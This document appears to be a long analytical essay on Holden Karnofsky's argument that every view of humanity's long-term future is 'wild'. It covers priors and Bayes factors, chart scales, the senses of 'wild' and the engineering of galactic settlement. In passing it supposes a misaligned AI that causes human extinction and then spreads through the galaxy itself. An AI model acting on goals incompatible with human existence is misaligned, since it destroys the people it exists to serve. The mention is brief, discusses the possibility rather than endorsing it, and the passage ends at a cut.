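# The argument that every view of humanity's long-term future is wild

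## The doubt the argument is meant to answer

*All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* is an essay that Holden Karnofsky published on his blog, Cold Takes, in July 2021. Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The essay opened a series on the hypothesis that the twenty-first century is the most important in human history, because AI could speed up science and technology enough to give our civilization the means to settle the galaxy. In his summary of the series, *The "most important century" blog post series*, he explains that by "most important" he means that people alive this century have a chance to affect huge numbers of people to come. He left the evidence about AI for later instalments and began with an objection he expected readers to have already, that the whole picture is too strange to be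 true.

When someone says that AI may decide humanity's entire future within a few decades, a listener needs no technical knowledge to reply that people in every age have thought their own time decisive and that nearly all of them were wrong. *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2020), gives an old example. Li Si, a thinker of the Qin dynasty, urged his ruler to crush the feudal lords and unify China, and called the opportunity "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China, and the consequences were large, but if Li Si meant the words literally, he was wrong to think it the most important moment. MacAskill attributes this kind of mistake to salience. People see the events around them vividly, cannot see the technologies and institutions of the future at all, and take the past for granted.

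The listener has two reasons for doubt. If there are going to be a great many centuries, only one of them can be the most important, and it probably isn't this one. Vanity and excitement also lead people to believe that their own time is decisive, whether or not it is. Karnofsky imagines his reader raising both objections, saying that the odds of living in such a time look infinitesimal and that the odds that Karnofsky has "delusions of grandeur (on behalf of all of Earth, but still)" look far higher.

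A good deal of money and effort depends on whether this reply works. In an August 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy was already making very large decisions based on the hypothesis, although most of the reasoning for it was in informal conversations and unpublished documents. He now works at the AI company Anthropic, and in a later interview with Robert Wiblin he still spoke of "maybe humanity's most important event ever". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the world is "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", though he said he was not certain. People who distrust such claims will not trust them more because they come from people who build the technology.

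### Karnofsky's own years of doubt

Karnofsky calls a view "wild" when it should make us look twice because it puts us in a very special time. In the 2021 essay he writes that this wildness was "probably the single biggest reason I was skeptical for many years" of the claims he went on to defend. In a January 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he said that his number one objection in 2014 to stories about world-changing AI was that the whole thing sounded crazy, which made it suspicious. The objection, he said, did not concern any particular claim about AI, economics or safety research.

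In May 2012, Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of a small nonprofit that worried about superhuman AI and later took the name MIRI. He argued that an extremely powerful AI built to pursue a supposedly safe goal would still lead to catastrophe more than 90% of the time, because nobody could test the design first. He also argued that the institute had ignored the difference between a "tool", which works out options and shows them to a person, as Google Maps does with routes, and an "agent", which acts on its own calculations.

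His fullest account of the period, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), emphasizes yet another reason for his doubt. Karnofsky first met these ideas in 2007 and accepted even then that advances in AI might rank among the most important developments in history. He held back mainly because people with relevant expertise did not endorse the institute's worries, and he inferred that they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. He abandoned that inference between 2013 and 2015, as he got to know AI researchers, watched the reception of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a conference on AI risk. He concluded that there was no field of experts on the question, and so no unstated rebuttal. Some of his acquaintances had accused him of following an "absurdity heuristic", a gut resistance to anything that sounds wacky.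 He granted that this might have been a factor, "even a major one", but said that his conscious reasoning had been different.

The accounts are compatible. Karnofsky had taken the general impression that these ideas were "wacky" and "silly" as a sign that someone had a good argument against them, so the ideas' strangeness and the experts' silence both contributed to his doubt. But by his 2016 account, he changed his mind largely because he learned what AI researchers did and did not believe, and because AI itself progressed. His change of mind therefore does not show that the argument about wildness could persuade a skeptic by itself.

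*Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), a shorter version of the same account, also describes a change in how Karnofsky treats arguments that are simple, have no clear flaw, reach a surprising conclusion and make many people uncomfortable. He used to expect such arguments to fail on investigation. By 2016 he thought they generally deserved serious attention until someone found the flaw, which is a much weaker claim than that they deserve belief.

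### Where the idea of a decisive era comes from

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the claim before Karnofsky did. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and he used this to argue that the ethics of future generations is the most important part of moral theory. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that we live "during the hinge of history", and that if we act wisely for a few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. He went further in a talk at the Oxford Union in June 2015. He said that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, this may be the most critical part of the history of the universe, because only we could give rise to a galaxy-wide civilization lasting billions of years, and we could also prevent it.

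MacAskill, who collected these passages, points out that Parfit's books assert the claim without argument while discussing other things. The 2015 talk does contain one argument. While everyone lives on one planet, asteroids and other dangers could end human history. The danger is smaller once people have spread beyond it, so the critical time is before they do.

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) had already made a similar argument in more detail in *Pale Blue Dot*. He defined "now" as the few centuries around the reader's own date and gave two reasons for thinking it special. Our machines have begun to explore other worlds, and for the first time a species has become able to wipe itself out by its own actions. He called this period the "time of perils" and supposed that many planetary civilizations might go through it, some surviving and others not. He thought this was the only claim to a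 special place in the universe that held up, and he dismissed most of the others as "discredited self-congratulatory chauvinisms".

Sagan estimated that a visitor dropped at random into the Earth's history, past or future, would have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of landing in this critical moment. For comparison, 450 years is one ten-millionth of the planet's 4.5-billion-year age. He offered the figure as a measure of how remarkable our position is, but a skeptic can take it as a reason to doubt that we are in that position at all. Sagan's main facts, the bombs and the rockets, already existed, and nobody disputes them however improbable they would have looked in advance. A forecast about technology that does not exist yet has no such support.

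Sagan knew of a version of the skeptic's argument published by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Gott reasoned that we probably do not live near the beginning or the end of our species' existence, so he could use its age alone to estimate how long it will last. He put the lower bound at 12 years and the upper bound at 8 million, each with 97.5% confidence. Sagan found the argument "vaporish". He replied that we know more about our time than its date, and that what we know about weapons and spaceflight bears directly on how long we will last.

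MacAskill divides the reasons for believing in a decisive era into two groups. Sagan's and Parfit's reasons belong to what he calls the Time of Perils view, that the risk of human extinction is unusually high now. This view also requires that the risk fall later, since otherwise humanity probably has no long future to protect, and that people alive now can reduce it. The other group is the Value Lock-In view, that some technology will soon let whoever holds it fix their values for the rest of history. Its best-known defenders, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, think the technology is AI more intelligent than humans, which could improve itself and end up deciding how civilization uses everything within its reach. Karnofsky similarly thinks that whoever runs the expansion into space might determine, for billions of years, who governs the new settlements and by what values.

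Parfit and Sagan spoke of a few centuries, but the person in the opening conversation spoke of a few decades. Much of the later dispute is about whether evidence for the longer period also supports the shorter one. The claim's defenders also come from a narrow circle. The wiki entry *Hinge of history* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists Parfit, Toby Ord and Karnofsky as open supporters and Yudkowsky and Bostrom as implicit ones. These people read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

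The claim that we live in the most important time compares our century with all the time there will ever be. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, and the Milky Way has about a hundred billion stars. If civilization lasts and spreads, ours will be one of an enormous number of centuries, which makes it much harder to believe that it matters most.

### What the forecast is a forecast of

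The specific prediction under suspicion concerns transformative AI, a term Open Philanthropy coined for its own grantmaking. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He adds a more concrete version, which any of the following would satisfy:

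- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do the work behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016, or over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is itself the main driver of such a transition.

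The definition concerns the system's effects on the world. The system need not be conscious or match humans across the board, which is what people usually mean by artificial general intelligence. The standard is still very high, and Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it.

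In 2016 Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. By the 2023 podcast he thought it more likely than not that AI able to do all the key tasks humans do to advance science and technology would be developed this century. Neither forecast implies that this century is the most important ever. The industrial revolution transformed the world without settling its whole future, and transformative AI might do the same. The listener's arithmetic bears directly on "most important century ever" and only indirectly on "another industrial revolution, this time from AI". Karnofsky made the second claim easier to accept by pointing out that two transitions of this size have happened in the last 10,000 years or so, one of them in the last 300.

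### Prior, posterior and Bayes factor

To say how much strangeness should count, it helps to have the vocabulary of probability. A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering the specific evidence for it, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The Bayes factor connects them. It is the number of times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false, and it works on odds:

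posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Suppose a smoke alarm goes off at night in a house where a fire breaks out on 1 night in 1,000. The alarm sounds on 90% of nights with a fire and 1% of nights without one. It is therefore 90 times as likely to sound if there is a fire, which means the Bayes factor is 90. The prior odds of a fire are 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 90 to 999. The probability of a fire is only about 8%, even though the alarm is good evidence of one. Now suppose the sleeper remembers leaving a pan on a lit stove and thinks that this leads to a fire one time in ten. The prior odds are then 1 to 9, the same alarm raises them to 90 to 9, and the probability of a fire is about 91%.

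For a sense of scale, MacAskill notes that a randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance gives a Bayes factor of around 3, and that a factor of 100 counts by convention as "decisive". (A footnote in his chapter defines the Bayes factor as the ratio of the claim's probability to its negation's, given the evidence. That ratio is the posterior odds. His own calculations use the standard meaning.)

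Skeptics of the forecasts and technical arguments about AI hold that the prior probability is tiny and that false alarms are common. MacAskill defends a careful version of that position. In the 2021 essay, Karnofsky contends that facts most people already accept put us in an extraordinary time, even before AI is considered. In the podcast he said that, seen this way, the claim about AI becomes "only a moderate quantitative update, not a complete revolution" in one's thinking. To judge whether he is right, a reader has to decide whether strangeness counts against a forecast of transformative AI at all and, if it does, by what factor it should cut the odds.

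## Stating the argument so that it can be tested

Karnofsky wrote the 2021 essay for a general audience, and much of its effect comes from two charts and a conversational tone. To judge how much strangeness should count against a forecast, readers first need to know exactly what he claims and which claims support which conclusion.

### Three views of the galaxy's future

Karnofsky starts with his own view, which is that there is a good chance of a productivity explosion by 2100, a runaway acceleration in science and the economy. That could soon lead to a "technologically mature" civilization, which could send spacecraft across the galaxy, mine other planets, build robots and computers there, and set up lasting settlements powered by starlight. The settlers might be people or "digital descendants", minds that run on computers. He doesn't recommend this, and says that filling the galaxy might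 be bad, especially if it stopped other life from ever emerging.

Karnofsky then draws the history of the galaxy as a line. It runs from the beginning of the universe, 13.77 billion years ago, to about 1.4 billion years from now, when settlers have reached the whole galaxy. He got the 1.4 billion figure by dividing the distance to the Milky Way's outer edge by the speed of a fast spacecraft that already exists. The University of Maryland's *Colonization of the Milky Way* gives a similar answer with a rough calculation. A craft moving at 30 kilometers per second travels at about 1/10,000 of the speed of light, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so the crossing takes about a billion years. Karnofsky thinks his figure is probably a massive overestimate. A craft at a tenth of the speed of light would need only a million years.

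If this is how things go, our position is unusual in several ways. We live just before the galaxy fills up, we are among the earliest people who will ever live, and our star is the one, out of hundreds of billions, whose inhabitants fill the galaxy. Karnofsky expects readers to think this belief is more likely a delusion than true. He responds by letting them disagree with him about when these events will happen.

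Karnofsky considers two slower scenarios. In one, AI has deeper limits than he thinks and galactic expansion is 500 years away, about as long as the time since the Scientific Revolution began. In the other, progress stagnates, civilizations fall and rise many times, and expansion becomes possible only after 100,000 years, ten times as long as civilization has existed. He calls this second scenario the conservative view, and its timeline looks the same as his first chart because the difference between them "isn't even a pixel". In the August 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said that even on the longer schedule we seem to be living in "the most important pixel".

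The arithmetic supports him. The line covers about 15.2 billion years, so each pixel on a chart 1,500 pixels wide stands for about 10 million years.

| Expansion begins after | Share of the whole timeline | Width on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 150 million | 1/100,000 of a pixel |
| 500 years | 1 in 30 million | 1/20,000 of a pixel |
| 100,000 years | 1 in 150,000 | 1/100 of a pixel |

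The chart would have to be about 39 meters wide, on a screen with 100 pixels to the inch, for the 100,000 years to fill a single pixel. As drawn, they take up a hundredth of a pixel. But they include a thousand centuries, and the chart gives no reason to single out any one of them.

Karnofsky's phrase "tiny sliver" doesn't fit his own numbers. He uses it for the time in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated, and says that we live at the very beginning of it. If filling the galaxy takes 1.4 billion years, that period is about 9% of the timeline. The wait before the filling starts is tiny, but the filling itself would be a tiny part of the timeline only if the ships were much faster, or if the settled galaxy then lasted for tens of billions of years, as Karnofsky thinks it might.

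Karnofsky admits that the conservative view is less urgent for people alive today, and he writes in his summary of the Cold Takes series that longer time frames "would put us in a less wild position". When he calls the two views the same "in the scheme of things", he means on the scale of the chart.

The remaining option is the skeptical view, that nobody from Earth will ever spread through the galaxy. Karnofsky lists reasons why this might be so, among them impossible engineering, lack of interest, extinction and rival aliens. He gives them a combined probability of more than 50%, so he thinks the skeptical view's prediction is probably right. He objects only to people who think these reasons are collectively "overwhelmingly likely" to hold. He excludes extinction by a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals are incompatible with human existence, because the AI could spread through the galaxy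 itself. He counts that future with his own view and the conservative one.

### Why the axis is linear

A reader may suspect that the chart creates the effect. A linear axis gives every year the same width, so the recent past always shrinks to a line at the edge. Charts that look alarming on a linear axis often look ordinary on a logarithmic one, where each tenfold increase in time gets the same width.

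Karnofsky answers this in a footnote, saying that a logarithmic version looks no less weird because the milestones in the middle are still tiny distances apart compared with the stretches before and after them. This holds if the axis counts time from the beginning of the universe. His chart puts the first tools 3.3 million years ago. The time since then takes up about 1/4,600 of the line on the linear version, and about 1/40,000 on a logarithmic axis that starts a million years after the Big Bang.

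On a logarithmic axis that measures time from the present, or from 2100, nothing seems crowded any longer. If the axis starts one year from the present and runs back to the Big Bang, the last 10,000 years take up about 40% of it. Karnofsky says this is probably the least weird-looking version, but he rejects it because choosing 2100 as the center already assumes that 2100 is special. He's right, because the same chart centered on the unification of China would spread out Li Si's age just as much.

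Karnofsky uses a linear axis mainly because he claims that we live in the most important small number of years out of a very big number, and a linear axis shows that comparison directly. But it also gives equal weight to every year, including billions of years in which nobody existed who could have wondered about their place in history. In the EA Forum thread under Karnofsky's essay, a reader posting as Ward suggested counting lives instead. About 7 billion of the 115 billion humans ever born are alive now, and Ward estimates that they have had about 15% of all human experience so far. Counted this way, the present isn't a strange place to be, at least compared with the past.

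Karnofsky replied that our position is wild because we are so early compared with the galaxy's whole population across time. This still holds if we count lives instead of years. If settlers reached only one star in a million, or 100,000 stars, and each supported 10 billion people, a million billion people would be alive at once. Everyone born up to now would equal about 1 in 9,000 of that single generation. The strangeness therefore depends on the size of the future, and the long empty past on the left of the chart contributes much less than it seems to.

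### The premises and the weak conclusion

In Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, the whole series in book form, Karnofsky reduces the essay to two observations. It appears likely that we will eventually be able to spread throughout the galaxy, and no other life form seems to have done so yet. He calls these sufficient to show that we live in an incredibly important time. They leave several steps unstated, and the first is stronger than he needs. Being able to settle the galaxy is also different from doing it, and he gives the latter a probability below one half. Here is a fuller version that uses only what the argument requires:

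1. No civilization has visibly settled the galaxy so far.
2. Nobody knows enough about technology, human choices, extinction or aliens to be nearly certain that settlers from Earth will never fill it.
3. If settlers from Earth do fill it, they will start within about 100,000 years, and they will vastly outnumber everyone who has lived up to now.
4. In that case people alive today live in an extraordinary time, whichever century the settling starts in.

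The weak conclusion is that every view of humanity's long-term future is strange. A person either thinks there is a real chance that we live in an extraordinary time or is nearly certain of something that nobody is in a position to know.

The argument depends on the probability that a person gives to settlement. If it is more than negligible, premises 3 and 4 imply that the person should give the same probability to our living in an extraordinary time. If it is negligible, premise 2 implies that the person is overconfident. These two cases cover everyone, as long as "negligible" means the same thing in both.

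People disagree about where to draw that line. One commenter in the thread, Michael St Jules, put the chance of large-scale space settlement near 50% and said he would want a really strong argument before considering a figure as extreme as 1%. The philosopher David Thorstad defends much lower numbers for ambitious claims about the future. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism, he observes that people can invent countless detailed stories about the long term, most of which exclude one another, so most must have tiny probabilities. His example is the hypothesis that everyone in the future will be tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever, which he would put below 1 in 10^100.

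Thorstad's main target is a different claim, that the risk of extinction is high now and will soon fall to almost nothing for a million years or more. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell applied the dispute to space in a reply to the post. He said that Thorstad seemed to assume that interstellar colonization could not happen within two millennia, and called this "a massive failure to properly account for model uncertainty". Both have a point, because the word "settle" covers claims of very different strength. It takes great confidence to rule out that any descendant or machine of ours will ever reach other stars, but much less to doubt that settlements will cover the whole galaxy and remain stable for billions of years, since that requires many things to go right together. Premise 2 is safer if it makes only the modest claim, but Karnofsky's phrase, "robust, stable settlements throughout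 our galaxy and beyond", is closer to the ambitious one.

Premise 3 also goes a little beyond the essay, since Karnofsky never explains why 100,000 years is the longest delay worth considering. Suppose that expansion starts in 500 million years, while the Earth is still habitable. That delay is about 3% of the timeline, or roughly 50 pixels, which would be visible on the chart. We would no longer live close to the great change, but we could still be among the first people. A constant population of 10 billion, with each person living for a century, would add only 5 × 10^16 people over that period, and a settled galaxy could produce many times that number. Our closeness to the change is therefore a separate claim from our earliness in the human population, and a very long delay would undermine only the claim about closeness.

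The argument needs premise 1 to conclude that our star is unusual as well as our date. Premise 1 also rules out the possibility that we are latecomers in a crowded galaxy. Someone who doubted the premise could still accept that we live early in our own civilization's history.

### What the strong conclusion adds

Most of the essay's admirers took more from it than the weak conclusion. When the essay appeared on the discussion site LessWrong, a curator wrote below Karnofsky's text that it showed why believing our time is important is "no more crazy than thinking it isn't". Another reader there concluded that people can no longer simply apply the absurdity heuristic. To get from the weak conclusion to anything like this, the argument needs further premises:

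5. Strangeness counts against a forecast of transformative AI only because the forecast, if true, would put us in an extraordinary time.
6. The reasons for thinking that we may live in such a time do not depend on any argument about AI, and they are much firmer than those arguments.
7. Once a person accepts that we may live in such a time, it is only somewhat more surprising that the decisive change should come in this century.

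**Strong conclusion:** strangeness should not weigh much against the forecast that transformative AI will arrive this century.

Karnofsky comes closest to this wording in the forum thread. He grants that a reasonable person could find the conservative view significantly more attractive because it is less wild, but he thinks we shouldn't demand "an inordinate burden of proof" for moving from that view to his. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, had asked him whether the reasoning had two steps, first accepting that the decisive century may well fall within the next 10,000 years and then asking how likely that makes it to be the present one. Karnofsky said this sounded right. Premises 6 and 7 correspond to those steps.

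Karnofsky accepts that some burden of proof remains. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a later part of the series, he counts our living so early as evidence for his hypothesis, but still finds a starting probability about 100 times lower than the one he wants to defend. The LessWrong curator's version, that the two beliefs are equally crazy, is therefore a stronger claim than Karnofsky's.

The weak conclusion does not depend on any claim about AI. The strong conclusion needs premises 2, 3 and 4 as well as the three new ones, because a reader who could be nearly certain that nobody will settle the galaxy would have no reason to start from the view that our era is extraordinary. But it does not depend on the claim in the essay's title, that every view of humanity's future is wild. The strong conclusion would be equally well supported if the skeptical view were ordinary but mistaken.

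It also matters which forecast the strong conclusion is used to defend. In 2021 Karnofsky gave transformative AI about a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. If it did, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events, and if that happened too, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them would be able to create a stable civilization across the galaxy for billions of years. The chance of all three is therefore at least 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 6. The listener's complaint about living at the most important time applies fully only to this combined forecast.

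### Three senses of "wild"

Garfinkel also noticed, three days after the essay appeared, that Karnofsky was using "wild" in more than one sense. In the temporal sense, a view is wild if it implies that we live at an unusually notable time. In the structural sense, the world or the course of human history is itself odd, no matter who is looking at it or when. In a footnote, Garfinkel added an epistemic sense, in which a level of confidence is wild, and he took this to be mostly a synonym for "irrational".

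Garfinkel drew the distinction because he doubted that every kind of wildness bears on the listener's suspicion. Quantum mechanics is very strange, he pointed out, but its truth doesn't make a person who believes that their own century is decisive any less likely to be mistaken. That likelihood depends on how often people reason badly about their place in history, how often bad reasoning leads to this belief, and how often good reasoning does. He gave the example of a universe in which only our solar system ever harbors life and long-distance space travel is impossible. That universe would be odd, but he couldn't see how its oddness would change any of these probabilities. Temporal wildness can change how often good reasoning leads to the belief, because a careful person is more likely to be living in the decisive time if that time is probably near.

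Karnofsky replied on 29 July 2021 that he had meant the temporal sense, not the structural one. He kept to that sense when another reader, Nathan Young, asked whether a galaxy run by a single misaligned AI would count as wild if the AI might just repeat the same trivial thing. Karnofsky said that however dull the galaxy became afterwards, it would be wild to live in the century, or even the 100,000 years, that produced such an AI, because people living then might still influence the outcome.

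In the essay itself, Karnofsky is less consistent. He uses the temporal sense when presenting his own view and throughout the conservative one, but shifts when he turns to the skeptical view. He first says that many ways of failing to settle the galaxy are "wild" in their own way, and since these include hidden aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation, he seems to mean the structural sense. He then uses the epistemic sense, saying that dismissing settlement altogether would require "wild" confidence about technology, people's choices, extinction or aliens. In the next part he combines two senses in one sentence, calling it wild to think we are "basically assured" of never spreading through the galaxy and also wild to think that we have a decent chance. He is criticizing a person's reasoning in the first half of that sentence and describing a belief he holds and considers reasonable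 in the second.

In August 2021 a reader objected that species come and go on Earth all the time, and that humans could go extinct along with the computers that an advanced AI would need. Karnofsky agreed in October that if humanity died out before any meaningful expansion, the outcome "would not be particularly wild". He would only find it wild to be sure, or nearly sure, that this will happen. At least one possible future is therefore ordinary in the temporal sense. The title is true only if a "view" means a set of probabilities and if "wild" can describe either a future or near-certainty about it.

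The weak conclusion avoids this ambiguity because it identifies a separate problem for each side. Karnofsky can still tell the firm skeptic that they are overconfident, but he can no longer say that their picture of the world is as strange as his. A milder skeptic who gives settlement a 5% chance escapes most of the criticism, because they are not nearly certain of anything and accept only a 5% chance of living in an extraordinary time.

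Another reader, Peter Hartree, asked Karnofsky what kind of double take he had in mind. He answered, "I'm not sure I can totally spell it out", and said that much of the essay was about a raw intuition that something is weird. He offered two interpretations. One was the suspicion of ego and wishful thinking that the essay had already attributed to its reader. The other was that if we really were in an unusually important position, more people would be remarking on it.

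Under the second interpretation, which doesn't involve dates, a person can accept everything on Karnofsky's chart and still ask why, if this is the century that matters, so few people have noticed. A similar worry kept Karnofsky from accepting the ideas about AI before 2015, when he took experts' silence as a sign that they had good counterarguments. The question is also a difficulty for premise 5, which allows strangeness to count in only one way. Karnofsky's answer was that we should "bite these bullets" and accept that something very important is happening without getting the attention it deserves. The age and size of the galaxy can't settle whether he is right.

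## Testing the futures in which nobody settles the galaxy

Karnofsky already gives the skeptical view a probability of more than 50%, so a reader who rejects his argument has to show that the skeptical view is close to certain.

Leaving aside aliens and simulations, there are four reasons to think nobody will settle the galaxy: expansion is impossible, nobody wants it or someone prevents it, settlements do not last, or humanity dies out first. Moderate doubts easily add up to a probability above one half. If each of the four had an independent 20% chance of stopping expansion, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%. To reach 99% in the same way, each would need a chance of about 68%. Near-certainty therefore requires either strong confidence in one reason or fairly strong confidence in all four.

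### What the journey would take

Karnofsky refers readers to a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for the engineering of space settlement. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate what it would take to send a self-copying machine to every galaxy that a spacecraft can still reach. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does and to automate any task a person can perform. On that basis, they expect artificial intelligence and self-copying machines within the next few millennia.

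1. **The payload.** A "replicator" lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself and whatever else it needs. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a mass of 30 grams, partly because an acorn, which can weigh a gram, is a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. As an upper limit they take 500 tons, from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas that needed only basic AI and took 500 years to copy itself.
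2. **The brakes.** The launcher can stay at home, but the probe has to carry the fuel to stop. Its launch mass is the payload's mass multiplied by exp[artanh(v/c) ÷ u], where v/c is its speed and u its exhaust speed, both as fractions of the speed of light. With nuclear fission, u is about 0.04. Stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light then takes 31 tons, and stopping it from 80% takes 32 million tons. Fusion brings the second figure down to about 14 tons.
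3. **The losses.** Dust will destroy some probes. Two per galaxy are enough at the lower speeds, and forty at 99% of the speed of light.
4. **The power.** The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the sun, made out of the planet Mercury. One square kilometer of solar panels powers the first mining. Each batch of collectors powers more mining, and after 31 years Mercury is gone.
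5. **The launch.** With fusion brakes there are 1.5 billion probes to send, two to each of 760 million galaxies. Each needs 9 × 10^20 joules, which makes 1.4 × 10^30 in all. The swarm captures a third of the sun's 3.8 × 10^26 watts and the launcher wastes half of that, so the job takes six hours.

The slower fission probes would need half an hour of the swarm's output and could reach 116 million galaxies. If the replicators weighed 500 tons, the launches would take about 750 to 11,400 years.

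Karnofsky's argument requires much less than this, because it concerns one galaxy. If someone sent Freitas's 500-ton machine to a nearby star at a tenth of the speed of light, using nuclear fission to brake, the same equation gives a launch weight of about 6,300 tons. The launch would need about 2.8 × 10^21 joules, which is six times the world's energy use in 2008, or twelve times with a launcher that wastes half. That is an enormous amount of energy, but nobody would have to take a planet apart to get it. Once the first machine arrived, most of the others could be made by copying, since 38 doublings produce more machines than the galaxy's 250 billion stars.

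Armstrong and Sandberg name the dust and the rockets as the weakest parts of their design. They assume that a fission rocket can use 90% of the available energy, but current reactor designs could use only a little over 50%. At 50%, the probe would weigh about 3,400 tons instead of 31, and the launch would take two days instead of half an hour, so their conclusion would hold even if the rockets were much less efficient than they assume. Ten times as much coarse dust between the galaxies would be a bigger problem, because it would make it hard to get beyond our immediate neighbors.

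The replicator is a bigger gap, and I think the biggest, because no one has built a machine of any size that can copy itself from raw rock. Living things show that physics allows self-copying, but they do it surrounded by water, air and other living things. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that it is much easier to show that a device is compatible with physics than to estimate when, how or whether anyone could build it.

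### Objections to crews and objections to machines

In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, the essayist Freddie deBoer says that "we will therefore never colonize the stars". He argues that ships almost certainly can't reach even 10% of the speed of light, that trips to habitable planets would take centuries even at that speed, that nobody will learn to freeze and revive travelers, and that a ship on which generations live and die would fail. He mistakenly attributes the speed limit to "simple relativity reasons". At a tenth of the speed of light, relativity adds less than 1% to the energy a ship needs, and the difficulty is supplying that energy at all.

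For the failure of generation ships he relies on the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, who set out his case in Scientific American's *What Will It Take for Humans to Colonize the Milky Way?*. A ship that carries people for centuries has to hold a complete, self-recycling ecosystem, so it should be big. It also has to speed up and slow down, so it should be small, and Robinson suspects that no size satisfies both demands. The travelers' gut bacteria evolved on Earth and might not cope. The ship's rulers would have to control births and assign jobs, and the children would never have agreed to any of it. If the travelers did arrive, they would face either alien life, which might kill them, or a dead planet that would take centuries to make livable. (Robinson also says that the star Tau Ceti is 100 billion times farther away than the Moon. The correct figure is about 300 million, though that hardly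 makes the trip short.)

This is a strong case against sending people, but Robinson doesn't conclude that the trip is impossible. He calls it "a project of extreme difficulty" and wants a sustainable civilization on Earth, a trial ark orbiting the sun and robotic exploration of nearby stars before anyone leaves. Natalie Zutter (2016) compared this essay with one he had published shortly before and found this one more hopeful.

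Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in physics, declares in his book *More Everything Forever* that "We aren't leaving the Earth," according to a critical review in The Space Review (2025). Much of his evidence concerns Mars, where the gravity is low, the radiation high and the soil poisonous. In an interview with the podcast network TWiT, he estimated that a Martian society able to survive without Earth would need half a billion to a billion people to run its industries.

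The reviewer replies that Becker confuses what nobody can do now with what nobody can ever do, and compares settling Mars today with building an F-35 fighter in 1925. In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) makes the same reply at greater length and with much scorn. Becker argued that a Mars base like the one Elon Musk plans would die without supplies from Earth. Ćirković answers that any settlement starts out dependent and that Becker is judging all future settlements by one early plan. He compares Becker to a Sumerian engineer who knows only stone wheels and decides that lands without the right stone will never have carts.

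The analogy shows that Becker hasn't proved "never", but it doesn't show that Mars settlers will become independent. Ćirković calls their independence almost certain and refers readers to the work of the Mars advocate Robert Zubrin. He also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling space settlement impossible and then warning that it will waste resources. The two claims are consistent, because people can waste a great deal of money on something impossible. Ćirković also isn't a neutral judge, since Armstrong and Sandberg thank him for his help with their paper.

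Most of these objections concern human bodies and human societies. Karnofsky's definition of settlement includes machines descended from our civilization, which would face a different set of difficulties.

| Difficulty | For a human crew | For machines |
|---|---|---|
| Decades or centuries in transit | Several generations aboard, or a kind of sleep nobody can induce | Parts must last, or repair themselves |
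| Weightlessness and radiation | Harm to health and perhaps to reproduction | Radiation can harm electronics |
| Closed ecosystem, inbreeding, confinement | Severe | None |
| A livable destination | Essential, unless people live in artificial habitats | An asteroid and starlight may be enough |
| Building an industry from nothing | Perhaps a very large population | A replicator, which nobody has built |
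| Dust, and fuel for braking | Serious | Serious, but a lighter load helps |

Nick Beckstead reached a similar result when he reviewed the question for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford. He spent 36 hours on the review and interviewed four people. He found no book or scientific paper arguing that space colonization is impossible, and thought this was only partly because enthusiasts write most of the literature. The best skeptic he found was the novelist Charles Stross, who doubted that a colony of fewer than hundreds of thousands of people could replace Earth's industry. But Stross thought we would probably colonize the stars if we developed advanced AI and robots. He was less sure than Beckstead that we would develop them.

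Some doubts remain about machines. Geoffrey Landis, another of the four, pointed out that few machines can work for hundreds or thousands of years, and that nobody has shown that self-repair would solve this. Dust seems more manageable. At a tenth of the speed of light, a grain weighing a hundredth of a milligram would hit with the energy of about 1 kilogram of TNT, which a shield could plausibly withstand.

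DeBoer also rejects the idea of copying minds into computers as "a dualist fantasy", because it treats consciousness as separate from the body that produces it. Karnofsky thinks DeBoer's view is the odd one, because it implies that brains are so special that no machine could ever do what they do. A machine that mines asteroids and builds more machines needn't contain a copied human mind, so the feasibility of expansion doesn't depend on who is right. The value of a galaxy full of such machines is a separate question.

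### Nobody goes, or nobody stays

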